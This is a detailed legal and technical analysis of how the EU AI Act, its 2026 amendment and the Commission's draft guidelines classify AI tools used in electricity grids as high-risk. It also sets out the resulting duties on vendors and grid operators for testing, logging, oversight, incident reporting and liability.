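An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and pressure equipment, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex lists AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Control-room software is rarely a regulated product, so its status usually depends on whether it counts as a "safety component" under point 2.

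### The definition and its 2026 amendment

Article 3(14) of the Act defines a safety component as one that either fulfils a safety function or endangers the health and safety of people or property if it fails or malfunctions.

Recital 55 describes safety components of infrastructure as those that directly protect its physical integrity, or people's health and safety and property, but that the system does not need in order to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. Components used solely for cybersecurity do not count. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties.

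An emergency stop button fits recital 55's description of a safety component well, because a machine can run without one. A program that monitors lines for overloads resembles the button, but a grid would not run properly for long without automatic generation control. Read strictly, recital 55 would therefore exclude a machine-learning version of that controller. A recital cannot override an article, though, and the controller could still meet the failure test in Article 3(14).

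The definition changed in July 2026 with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Lawmakers thought the old wording was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. They made three changes that matter for grids:

- A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property.
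- Under the new Article 6(1a), an AI system is not a safety component if its only use is for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Under Article 6(1b), a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component despite that exclusion.

The amendment applies to Annex III as well as to regulated products. The exclusion in Article 6(1a) begins "For the purposes of this Regulation, including paragraph 1 of this Article", and paragraph 1 covers regulated products. The word "including" would be pointless if the exclusion applied only to those products. Article 6(1b) is an exception to that exclusion, so it must apply at least as broadly. The new definition of a safety function is in Article 3, which defines terms for the whole Act.

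The narrowing is modest because it leaves the failure test in place. A learned controller that adjusts the voltage on a local network to reduce energy losses has no safety function. But it would still be a safety component if a malfunction could raise the supply to homes from 230 to 280 volts and start fires. This limits how far a vendor can avoid the classification by describing a tool's purpose differently.

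The wording is unclear about failures that could damage property but hurt nobody. Article 3(14) covers both people and property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". If the controller's failure could destroy a transformer in an empty substation, the controller would meet the Article 3(14) definition, but Article 6(1a) might exclude it as an efficiency tool, and Article 6(1b) might not reverse that exclusion. The utility's opponent could reply that a program able to destroy a transformer does not deal solely with "non-safety related aspects" of efficiency. That seems the better reading, but the text allows either.

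### The Commission's draft guidelines

The most detailed official reading of these terms is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May, two months before the amendment. Its web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gave 23 July as the end of the consultation. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, an article from the compliance company Secure Privacy. It appears not to have done so by early December.

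Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a company that classifies its tool differently should record its reasons. It has some time to do this because the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

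According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system must meet three conditions to be high-risk under the draft. The provider must intend it as a safety component, and it must be intended for use in running one of the services in point 2, such as electricity supply. The organisation using it must also be a critical entity, designated by a member state under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

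For the first condition, the draft lists six safety functions:

- detecting situations that could directly lead to physical harm
- detecting a need for maintenance, where neglecting it could directly put the infrastructure and people or property at risk
- preventing physical harm
- controlling or limiting it
- reducing its consequences
- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function

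The Commission writes that a system is a safety component in critical infrastructure "only if" it performs one of these functions, which leaves out the failure test. In the chapter on regulated products, the Commission applies both tests and gives an example much like the voltage controller. In that example, an AI system makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. This is not a safety function, but the system is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion.

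The "only if" list is hard to defend after the July amendment, which says that systems whose failure would be dangerous "shall qualify as safety components". Infrastructure could arguably be treated differently, because Article 3(14) refers to a component of "a product or of an AI system" and a power grid is neither, so the Commission has to use recital 55 to interpret "safety component". But recital 55 also mentions the risks from a component's failure. The Commission should either add the failure test to the final version or explain why it does not apply to a grid.

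The draft also concentrates on physical damage to the infrastructure. A burning transformer clearly counts as harm, but a power cut that damages no equipment might count only as an interruption of service. The Commission applies this reasoning to a program that analyses road traffic, which may affect the availability of services without directly causing harm. Yet recital 55 gives disruption of social and economic life as one reason for the whole category, and a long power cut can kill people who depend on electric heating or medical equipment.

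The Commission's draft also says that a company should consider whether another system would directly protect the infrastructure and prevent the harm. A utility that keeps the old 500 MW rule running behind its neural network therefore has a better argument that the network is not high-risk. This gives utilities a useful reason to keep backups, provided that authorities check that the backups work and are independent. NERC's cybersecurity standards, by contrast, require companies to ignore redundancy when they classify a device.

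### Which companies count

The critical-entity condition is easy to miss because the draft's introduction to critical infrastructure mentions only the other two conditions, and this one appears under a later heading. Under this condition, the same neural network for protecting transformers is high-risk when a national transmission operator uses it, but not when a small town's utility with no critical-entity designation does.

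Member states had until July 2026 to identify their critical entities, organisations whose failure would seriously disrupt an essential service. In electricity, these could include network operators, suppliers, power producers, market operators and companies that run storage or combine many customers' flexible demand. The Commission excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production, although it could include those in the ordinary electrical parts of a nuclear plant.

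The legal basis for requiring designation is open to question. The Act borrows its definition of critical infrastructure from the directive, which defines it as an asset, network or system that is necessary for an essential service. Because that definition concerns the equipment, a line can meet it whether or not a government has designated the line's owner. The Commission nevertheless reads the reference to the directive as requiring designation. This avoids placing the full set of duties on every small utility, but a court could decide that the Act does not support it.

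Designation also creates a practical problem for vendors, who must classify a product before they sell it but may not know which customers are designated, because governments may keep the names of critical entities confidential. The Commission suggests that a vendor can build the product to the high-risk requirements without knowing the names. A designated utility can also demand compliance in its contract without explaining why. Many vendors would probably find one compliant version simpler to maintain than two, so some small utilities may benefit from rules that do not apply to them.

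### The electricity examples

The draft gives nine examples for electricity, which the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* repeats on a help page:

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone controls that guard a site | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |
| Anomaly detector that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | No reason beyond the stated purpose |
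| Demand forecaster used to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Assistant that predicts consumption and makes recommendations | No | No direct safety function |
| Imbalance forecaster supervised by a person | No | No direct link to harm |
| Outage or incident warning tool | No | One precaution among several, and does not act by itself |
| Anomaly detector used for later improvements and checked by an operator | No | Only adds to the information for a decision |
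| Cybersecurity monitor | No | Used solely for cybersecurity |
| Checker of photographs of newly installed meters | No | No direct safety function |

The demand forecaster is the easiest system to exclude from the high-risk category. If it predicts 200 MW too little for tomorrow evening, the operator has hours to notice, reserves to cover the gap and relays to protect the equipment. The case for exclusion is weaker for a five-minute forecast that goes straight into dispatch software. Separate limits and protection systems would normally still prevent an error from causing damage, so the forecaster would probably not be high-risk, but the company should check that those systems do not depend on the same forecast.

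The first example is surprising beside the others because a camera that watches a fence is high-risk, while a program that warns of a coming blackout is not. It also seems to conflict with another passage in the draft, where the Commission says that a component designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties is not a safety component. An intruder is a third party in the ordinary sense. The Commission may have meant other kinds of third-party damage, such as harm through online intermediaries, but it should make that clear.

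### Anomaly detectors and outage warnings

Three of the nine examples are hard to tell apart. An anomaly detector that supports decisions on grid stability is high-risk, but an outage warning tool that detects anomalies and alerts the control room is not. Nor is an anomaly detector whose results an operator checks.

Suppose two vendors sell identical programs that watch for growing swings in power flow, which may disconnect lines and damage generators if they continue for several minutes. The program described as support for decisions on grid stability matches the high-risk example, while the one sold as an early warning of outages, to be used alongside other precautions, matches an exempt example.

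Whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends heavily on the provider's stated purpose. The European Commission looks for that purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, and warns that a disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material promotes a high-risk use. The second vendor therefore could not avoid high-risk status by changing one sentence, but it would have a good argument under the draft if it consistently described the program as a precaution.

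Timing could explain part of the difference, but not the exemption for outage warnings, which are useful only before an outage. The exempt anomaly detector may produce results for "future improvements", as a program that studies last month's data would. But the same example also describes anomalies found "when operating electricity grids" and checked by a human operator, which sounds like a control room.

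Human involvement cannot separate high-risk systems from the others either. The high-risk detector also supports a human decision, and the Commission says elsewhere in the draft that human involvement does not change whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III. Yet it treats the outage warning tool as not high-risk partly because the tool does not act by itself. Given the experiments on automation bias, a person's ability to intervene is weak evidence that a missed warning would be harmless.

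The best explanation is how much the grid depends on the tool. The Commission describes the outage warning as part of a range of measures and "not essential for the safe operation of the system". It also exempts a tool that predicts maintenance on gas pipelines, because the existing safety systems work independently of it. On this reading, the program that watches for growing swings is high-risk if staff rely on it alone, but may be exempt if a separate conventional detector would raise the alarm or relays would prevent the damage.

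That reading fits the passage on backups, but some examples from other sectors contradict it. The Commission classifies a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as high-risk without considering whether anything else would give a warning. It also classifies a system that recognises heavy loads on weak bridges as high-risk, although it notes that the bridges can be managed without the system. The Commission exempts a patrol robot in a heating plant because the robot can only detect problems, even though detection is the first item on the Commission's list of safety functions.

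The Commission's reason for exempting outage warnings has another weakness. The Commission points out that if the tool wrongly predicts an outage, "no outage is created". That addresses false alarms but not missed outages, which are the main danger of a warning tool. Its chapter on products describes malfunction more fully, including false negatives, late results, loss of availability and drift. If the Commission applied that description here, it would have to consider what happens when the tool fails to warn that a line is about to overload.

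### Imbalance forecasts

An imbalance forecast predicts whether an area will have too much or too little electricity in the next short period, often 15 minutes. In the Commission's example, a person supervises the model, and its forecasts support planning and influence companies in the market. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead those companies, affect grid stability and lead to problems with electricity supply, but it exempts the model because it sees no direct link to harm.

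Suppose a model predicts a 200 MW surplus in an area that will actually be 400 MW short. Power producers respond by cutting 200 MW, which increases the shortage to 600 MW. The operator restores the balance with 600 MW of its 1,000 MW of reserves, and nobody loses power. If a 700 MW power station then fails, the operator has only 400 MW of reserves left. Without help from neighbouring grids, it might have to disconnect 300 MW of customers.

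The model contributed to the outage only in combination with the producers' reactions and the power station's failure. This is a reasonable meaning of "no direct link", and some such limit is necessary, because otherwise almost any planning tool could be a safety component. But the reserves were there to cover the loss of a power station, and the bad forecast had already used most of them. Grid operators plan for such combinations, so the second failure is not a remote coincidence.

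The legal support for requiring a direct link is also mixed. Recital 55 uses the word "directly", but the failure test in Article 3(14) and the new Article 6(1b) do not. A company could argue that a system "endangers" people only when the link is fairly close. Its opponent could reply that lawmakers wrote a test of danger without requiring a direct cause, and repeated that test in 2026.

The exemption covers a forecast that a person supervises. If software used the forecast to switch reserves on and off automatically, the example would no longer apply, and the company would have to examine the forecast and the software together. The Commission treats AI systems that work together towards one high-risk purpose as a single system, so splitting a forecaster and a controller into separate products would not avoid classification.

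### Closed-loop controllers

None of the nine electricity examples is a learned controller that changes power flows or voltages by itself. In the nearest comparison, the Commission classifies a road system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk. Whether a grid controller is high-risk depends on its purpose and what happens if it fails.

The clearest case of a high-risk system is a neural network in a remedial action scheme that trips a generator to keep a line from overheating. It prevents physical damage and performs a function on the Commission's list, so it is high-risk if a designated critical entity uses it, unless an independent backup would reliably prevent the same damage.

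The voltage controller that reduces energy losses is not on that list, so it could avoid high-risk classification under the draft. The failure test would still make it high-risk if nothing else would stop a dangerous voltage. A fixed limiter that blocked every setting above 253 volts would change the analysis, because the controller could then fail without endangering anyone through high voltage. The utility would still have to consider other dangers, such as voltage low enough to overheat motors.

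A smart meter that houses a controller like the one Utilidata is developing may also contain a radio, which would make the meter a regulated product. Under the July amendment by the European Parliament and Council, a product does not meet the condition for the product route if it needs outside assessment solely because of risks, such as radio interference, that do not affect health or safety. The meter's software could still be high-risk under Annex III.

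A utility can also make an exempt tool high-risk by changing the tool's intended purpose. For example, it might buy an outage warning tool and connect it to circuit breakers, so that a warning automatically disconnects customers to protect a line. The utility may then take on the duties of a provider, even though another company built the model.

The table compares the draft with the failure test for the main grid tools, assuming that a designated critical entity uses them:

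| Tool | Under the draft guidelines | Under the Act's failure test |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead demand forecaster | Not high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
| Imbalance forecaster supervised by a person | Not high-risk | Arguable, if a bad forecast can exhaust the reserves |
| Outage warning tool | Not high-risk | Arguable, if staff have no other warning |
| Grid-stability anomaly detector | High-risk | Probably high-risk, unless a backup would prevent harm |
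| Learned remedial action scheme | High-risk | High-risk, unless a backup would prevent harm |
| Voltage controller that saves energy | Unclear | High-risk, if nothing else prevents dangerous voltages |

### Why the Article 6(3) exemption matters little

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system from high-risk classification if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, but the Commission wants it to interpret the four conditions narrowly.

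The Article 6(3) exemption rarely makes a difference for grid decision-support tools. A program that files maintenance reports has no direct safety function, so it falls outside point 2 and needs no exemption. Software that detects dangerous overloads does have a safety function, and its job is far more than procedural, so it does not qualify. McCann FitzGerald reaches the same conclusion, citing the Commission's view that no exception applies to a fire alarm controller because it helps prevent direct damage.

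The grid-stability detector shows why the individual conditions do not help. "Preparatory" work includes indexing and searching, but not evaluating a particular case, which the detector does when it warns that power swings are dangerous. The condition on patterns concerns human decisions, such as whether one shift approves outages more readily than another, while the detector looks for patterns in voltage readings. The detector also does not improve finished human work, because it warns the operator before the operator has decided what to do.

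A small procedural module inside a larger tool could meet one of the conditions for exemption on its own. Suppose one AI agent converts sensor records to a common format, a second looks for danger and a third recommends which line to disconnect. The first agent's task is narrow, but the Commission would assess all three together if their joint output influenced the decision. The first agent might be exempt only if it were separate and did not feed into that output.

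Companies also have a reason to argue that a tool is not a safety component at all, rather than rely on the Article 6(3) exemption. A provider that uses the exemption must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database, but neither duty applies if the system falls outside Annex III. The important disputes over grid software are therefore likely to concern the definition of a safety component.

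### How wide the category should be

Eurelectric, which represents Europe's electricity industry, favours a narrow definition. One argument for this is that a broad definition could make grids less safe by discouraging better software. Suppose a utility's old forecasting rules miss demand by 5% on average, and a neural network would miss it by 3%. If the network were high-risk, the utility would have to pay for extra documentation and oversight, while the old rules would probably fall outside the Act. A small utility might reasonably keep the less accurate method.

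A broad definition would also cover many tools, since European distribution companies already commonly use AI in their core operations. The EU's operating rules already make network operators responsible for keeping the grid secure, whatever software they use. If authorities had to supervise hundreds of ordinary forecasting tools, they would have less time for the few programs that can trip a power station.

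Researchers who object to the narrow approach argue that it leaves important uses outside the Act's main protections. Large blackouts usually develop through several failures, so a test based on one direct cause can exempt each tool that contributed. The 2003 alarm failure in Ohio, for instance, did not itself damage a line. A machine learning version of that alarm software could qualify for the Commission's exemption for outage warnings if its provider described it as one precaution among several.

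Other EU rules only partly fill the gap. The operating guideline imposes duties on the network operator but not on the vendor that trained the model, and the cybersecurity code covers only attacks. The Act also classifies each system separately, so it does not account for the risk of many operators relying on the same exempt forecasting system.

The industry's argument is strong for day-ahead forecasting, where operators have time, reserves and other tools to deal with an error. It is much weaker for real-time warnings that staff have come to depend on, because the main safeguard is the attention of people who expect the tool to alert them. The Commission could address this by counting a missed warning as a failure, while still keeping most forecasting tools out of the high-risk category. To be exempt, a vendor would have to show that an independent alarm or protection system would catch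 the danger, rather than just describe its product as a precaution.

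## What the EU AI Act requires of a high-risk grid system

Suppose a vendor builds a grid-stability anomaly detector, which the European Commission's draft guidelines treat as high-risk because it supports decisions on critical functions. The detector reads measurements from across the grid every ten seconds and warns control-room operators of growing swings in power flow. The customer runs a national transmission system, and its government has designated it a critical entity. Under the EU AI Act, the vendor has duties before anyone uses the detector, and both companies have duties for as long as it runs. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows how those duties read after the July 2026 amendment.

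### Who counts as the provider

The vendor is the provider because it develops the detector and supplies it under its own name, and the grid company is the deployer. A vendor based outside the EU has the same duties and must also appoint a representative in the EU.

Many grid companies build their own tools, and Eurelectric (2025) asked the Commission whether such a company is both provider and deployer. The Act's definitions suggest that it is. A provider can be a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, which includes first use for its own purposes. The grid company would therefore become the provider when its control room first used the detector, even if a contractor had written the code. The company and the contractor would need a written agreement on the information and technical access that the contractor must supply.

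The Act mostly does not apply to development before that day. Engineers can test a prototype on recorded data without meeting any of these duties, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which could include a trial in a live control room.

A grid company can also become the provider of someone else's product by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an exempt tool a high-risk purpose. The original vendor must then normally help by sharing documentation and known weaknesses, unless it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. A company that starts using an outage-warning tool for stability decisions could therefore have to document a model without knowing how it was designed.

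### Risks, tests and data

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the detector's life. The provider must identify foreseeable dangers to health and safety, including those from predictable misuse, reduce them through design where it can, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The main danger is a missed swing. One predictable misuse is the grid company switching off its old alarm after the detector has worked well for a year.

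The provider must test the detector against metrics and probability thresholds that it has set in advance, and the Act doesn't specify what those thresholds should be. If the provider aims to catch 99% of dangerous swings, the detector must catch about 300 of them without a miss to show this with 95% confidence. Few grids have had that many, so most of the evidence would come from simulation. The provider also needs a limit on false alarms. A detector that runs every ten seconds makes 8,640 checks a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% would interrupt the control room about nine times a day.

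Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also take account of the place and setting where the detector will run. The pattern of swings depends on the local generators and lines, so a model trained on a grid with mostly hydroelectric plants may give wrong results on one with mostly wind farms. If the vendor trains and tests the detector on data that reflect the customer's grid, the Act presumes that it has met the requirement on setting. The vendor must also identify gaps in the data, such as the lack of a recording of a grid collapse when the customer has never had one, and work out how to address them.

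Article 15 requires the detector's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to be at an "appropriate" level and to stay consistent over its life. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning in service to deal with feedback loops. For example, when the detector correctly warns of a dangerous swing, staff may reduce the flow on a line and the swing dies away. The records then show a large swing that ended harmlessly. A model retrained on those records could learn that such swings are safe and stop warning about them. To prevent this, the provider could mark every swing that ended because someone intervened.

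### Documentation and logs

The provider must write technical documentation before the detector enters service, keep it up to date, and keep it available to authorities for ten years. The provider must also give the grid company instructions for use that state the detector's tested accuracy, the conditions that could reduce it, the maintenance the detector needs, and how people should oversee it. The declared accuracy may be the most useful item, because the grid company can compare it with the detector's record in operation and complain if the two differ.

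The detector must also be able to record events automatically. For a grid system, Article 12 requires only that the logs help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It lists minimum log contents only for some biometric systems. A good log would contain the model version, its input measurements and the warnings displayed. A provider could argue that a list of warnings with their times was enough, but that would be nearly useless for investigating why the detector failed to give a warning.

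Whichever company controls the logs must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for a blackout investigation. After Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, European investigators took more than five months to publish their first factual report, so a grid company would be wise to keep its logs for several years.

### Human oversight

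Article 14 requires the provider to design the detector so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely.

Most of this suits a system that recommends or does something. An operator can override a recommendation to disconnect a line, but has nothing to override when the detector misses a swing and the screen stays blank. The experiments on pilots and radiologists also suggest that people who know a machine's limits can still miss its mistakes. Effective oversight of this detector would therefore need an independent source of information, such as a plain chart of power flows that staff check every few minutes. The provider could also test staff and software together on swings that the detector misses. The Act does not specifically require either measure, but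 an authority could ask how oversight would be effective without them.

The stop function raises a similar problem. Unlike stopping a machine tool, which usually makes it safe, stopping a detector leaves the control room without a warning. A "safe state" would therefore have to include an older alarm that takes over.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so it does not rule out closed-loop control. It requires two people to confirm a match made by certain biometric identification systems, but it does not require two people to confirm a grid system's decision to disconnect part of a city.

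### Self-assessment and registration

Before the detector enters service, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, the provider of a grid system does this check alone. It examines its own quality management system and documentation, signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. The marking on this detector would therefore be the provider's own statement that it complies, rather than a laboratory's certificate.

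Self-assessment is a lighter check than the outside review that NERC requires for remedial action schemes. It is quicker, and few outside assessors are likely to understand both neural networks and power swings. But the company that decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable loses money if it decides the risk is not. The Commission can require outside assessment for this category later, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors. In exceptional cases, such as to protect key infrastructure, a national authority can let a company start using a system while its assessment is under way.

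Article 49 requires high-risk infrastructure systems to be registered nationally instead of in the EU database, presumably because a public list would help attackers. But Article 26 forbids public authorities to use a high-risk system that they find is missing from the EU database. Read literally, this would stop a utility that counts as a public authority from using the detector. Lawmakers almost certainly did not intend this, but the July amendment did not change the wording.

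### What the grid company must do

As the deployer, the grid company must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the detector and tell the vendor about problems. As an employer, it must inform affected workers and their representatives before introducing the system.

The grid company must also ensure that any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Eurelectric asked the Commission to clarify what "input data" means. The Act defines it as the data from which a system produces its output, which here would be the live measurements. If a sensor fails at an important substation, or a new wind farm has no sensors, the company has to consider whether the remaining measurements still represent the grid well enough. The company would detect some causes of drift this way,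 but this duty does not require it to retrain the model.

If the company has reason to think that normal use of the detector may endanger people's health or safety, it must tell the vendor and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. Suspending use could be dangerous if staff have no other warning of power swings. The Act does not exempt systems that are hard to do without, so the company needs a fallback before it starts using the detector.

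The table shows how the main duties fall when the company buys the detector and when it builds its own:

| Duty | Company buys the detector | Company builds its own |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, testing and documentation | Vendor | Grid company |
| Self-assessment and CE marking | Vendor | Grid company |
| Trained staff, monitoring and input data | Grid company | Grid company |
| Keeping logs | Whoever controls them | Grid company |
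| Fundamental rights assessment | Nobody | Nobody |

### Eurelectric's objections

Eurelectric also asked whether a company that builds and uses its own system would have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (last row), a study of how the system could affect people's rights. Article 27 exempts all high-risk systems in the critical infrastructure category, no matter who builds them. A utility would still have to do an assessment for some other systems, such as one that judges customers' creditworthiness.

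Eurelectric makes a stronger case about cost. It argues that the documentation and logging requirements may make some projects uneconomic, and that a lack of resources could force companies to shut down useful algorithms. If compliance cost a provider €200,000 at the start and €50,000 a year, the total over five years would be €450,000. A learned voltage controller that saves a company €80,000 a year would save only €400,000 in that time, so the company might well switch it off. A vendor with ten customers could spread the same cost at €45,000 each. The burden is therefore heaviest on small tools that a company builds for itself.

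Some companies may also be unable to pass the cost on. Eurelectric's *Strategic Roadmap for digitalisation and AI in the energy sector* (2025) says that price regulation sometimes discourages local network companies from digitalising because it does not let them recover all the operating costs. Staff time spent on documentation is usually an operating cost.

The Act reduces some of this work. Small and medium-sized providers, and slightly larger companies, can use a simplified form for their documentation, but a national grid company would be too big to qualify. Any provider can combine its risk management with similar processes that other EU laws require. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, most forecasting tools avoid the compliance costs altogether. For the stability detector, much of the paperwork records tests that a careful company would run anyway. A company probably should not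 rely on a detector if it cannot afford to document how often the detector misses a dangerous swing.

### Reporting a serious incident

Suppose the detector misses a growing swing, several lines disconnect and a region loses power. The grid company must immediately inform the vendor and then the authority. The vendor must also report to the authority within two days of either company becoming aware of a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, within ten days if someone has died, and normally within 15 days for other serious incidents.

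The two-day deadline may apply less often than it seems to. Supply usually returns within hours or days, so a vendor could argue that even a national blackout was not irreversible. An authority could reply that a hospital cannot get back the hours it spent without power, but by that reasoning almost any outage would count as irreversible. If the blackout killed someone or seriously damaged property, the vendor would still have to report it under one of the longer deadlines.

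The Act allows an incomplete first report because two days is very little time to find out why a neural network gave no warning. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. If the model retrains automatically every morning, the provider would need to pause the retraining or save a copy of the model.

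Article 73 of the AI Act makes an exception for providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, who only have to report breaches of fundamental rights. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires designated critical entities to notify their government of significant disruptions, normally within 24 hours. A grid company that built its own detector could argue that this duty is equivalent, but a vendor would usually have no such duty and could not use the exception. The AI authority might therefore learn of a failure in a vendor's detector but not of the same failure in one the grid company built, which might appear in another authority's files only as a power cut.

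### Dates and standards

The rules for this category apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than lawmakers first planned. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment, which together made compliance more burdensome than expected. Every provider and deployer, including those whose tools are not high-risk, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

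The standards matter because the Act's requirements are so general. When the European Commission accepts a European standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. An authority then starts by assuming that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the European Union.

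By early December 2026, one standard, EN 18286, had completed the process. It covers quality management, meaning the provider's procedures for design, testing, data and changes. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the European standards bodies adopted it on 12 July, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The standard is not specific to any sector, so it changes less for a grid company than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests in claiming that it "changes everything". Compliance with it can show that a vendor has a procedure for setting an accuracy threshold, but not whether 99% accuracy is good enough for a stability detector.

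Other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems, is listed for publication in January 2027. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 35 standards still under development in the responsible committee, although not all of them support the Act. On 27 November, the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

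A provider can sell a grid system even if there is no standard for it to follow. The detector's provider could still assess its own system, but it would have to show by its own reasoning that its tests were adequate. For some biometric systems, a provider without a standard must use an outside assessor.

### Who enforces the rules

National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties. They can inspect the documentation and training data, and can obtain the source code if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient. Fines for breaching provider or deployer duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

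The amendment gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over many systems whose developer also makes the underlying general-purpose model, such as a large language model, but it excluded critical infrastructure. If a large AI company sold a stability assistant built on its own language model, national authorities would still supervise the assistant.

Each country chooses its own authority for the Act, and some have picked energy regulators. The German government chose the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates electricity and gas networks, as its main authority. Ireland's list of authorities includes its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities. An energy regulator is more likely than a general consumer agency to know whether a backup alarm would prevent damage. If it also sets network charges, it can allow for the cost of the documentation it demands. Where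 a country chooses another body, the Act requires the government to help that body and the energy regulator coordinate.

### Who pays for the damage

An authority can fine a provider, but the fine does not compensate anyone. Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* points out that the Act sets duties to meet in advance but no rules on liability afterwards. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI. Lawmakers instead extended the Product Liability Directive to software. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if nobody proves they were careless, and the new version applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026.

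That directive protects individuals, and it excludes property used only for professional purposes. Suppose the missed swing destroys a €5 million transformer and a voltage surge starts a fire in a house. The homeowner could claim under the directive if the detector was defective and caused the fire. The grid company could not claim for the transformer under the directive and would have to rely on its contract or on national law, which differs between countries. If the contract limited the vendor's liability to one year's fee of €300,000, the company could be left with €4.7 million of the loss. A company that had built its own detector would have no vendor to sue.

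The vendor's declared accuracy could help the grid company in such a dispute. If the vendor promised in the instructions that the detector would catch 99% of dangerous swings, but it caught 80% according to the logs, the company would have good evidence that the product was not what it had paid for. A single missed swing would be much weaker evidence, because a 99% detector is expected to miss some.

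ENTSO-E has called for safety standards for AI and for rules on liability in the control room. A safety standard for grid tools could limit how many swings a detector may miss, which EN 18286 does not. Liability rules could settle who is liable when a control-room operator follows a wrong recommendation or overrules a correct one. Without such rules, a cautious employee might follow the software because that is easier to defend afterwards, which would defeat the purpose of human oversight.

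The Commission's recent plans for the energy sector do not settle either point. When it consulted on its roadmap for digitalisation and AI in energy, it listed a clear liability framework among the actions respondents could support. The roadmap, published in June 2026, is a policy document, so it cannot create legal duties or rights to compensation by itself.

The proposal to amend the EU's electricity market rules, which followed on 17 July, would be binding if Parliament and the Council adopted it. According to Florence School of Regulation, it would require network companies to set up a voluntary framework for sharing grid data so that others could use it to develop and test new tools. The AI Act gives developers no right to such data. Shared data could help substantially in developing the stability detector. If a typical grid has three dangerous swings a year, one company would need 100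 years to record 300 of them, while 20 companies could do it in five. The actual gain would be smaller because neighbouring grids often record the same swing and a distant grid may behave differently. The proposal leaves the safety duties for AI systems to the AI Act, so a vendor with better data would still choose its own accuracy threshold and assess its own detector.

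## Models that change after approval

A self-assessment, a type test or a utility's own trial measures how a model behaves at the time of the check. The provider of the stability detector could assess it in January and by June supply a version that gives warnings in different situations. Or the detector could stay the same while the grid changes. Of the binding rules for grid software in North America and Europe, only the EU AI Act appears to deal explicitly with models that keep learning in service.

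### Four kinds of change

Drift leaves the model unchanged, so staff have no change to record under NERC's change-control standard. Reserves can keep drift from affecting the balancing scores for a long time, though the quality criteria that TOP-010 requires might reveal it earlier in a tool used for real-time assessments. The AI Act addresses drift more directly by requiring providers of high-risk systems to keep reviewing how those systems perform in use.

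Scheduled retraining, such as every Sunday night, gives staff time to test each new version but would probably not change the software record that CIP-010 requires. If the model is part of a remedial action scheme, it is unclear whether new parameters count as a functional change that a reliability coordinator must review. Under the AI Act, the treatment of a retrained model depends largely on whether the provider planned the retraining when it first assessed the system.

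Vendors decide when to release updates, which may change the program, the model or both. Ampyx Cyber has warned that an update to the model can bypass a utility's change process. In Europe, the vendor of a high-risk system has to decide whether an update needs a new assessment, but the customer may hear little about it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), finds that the Act contains little on how companies should notify each other of modifications.

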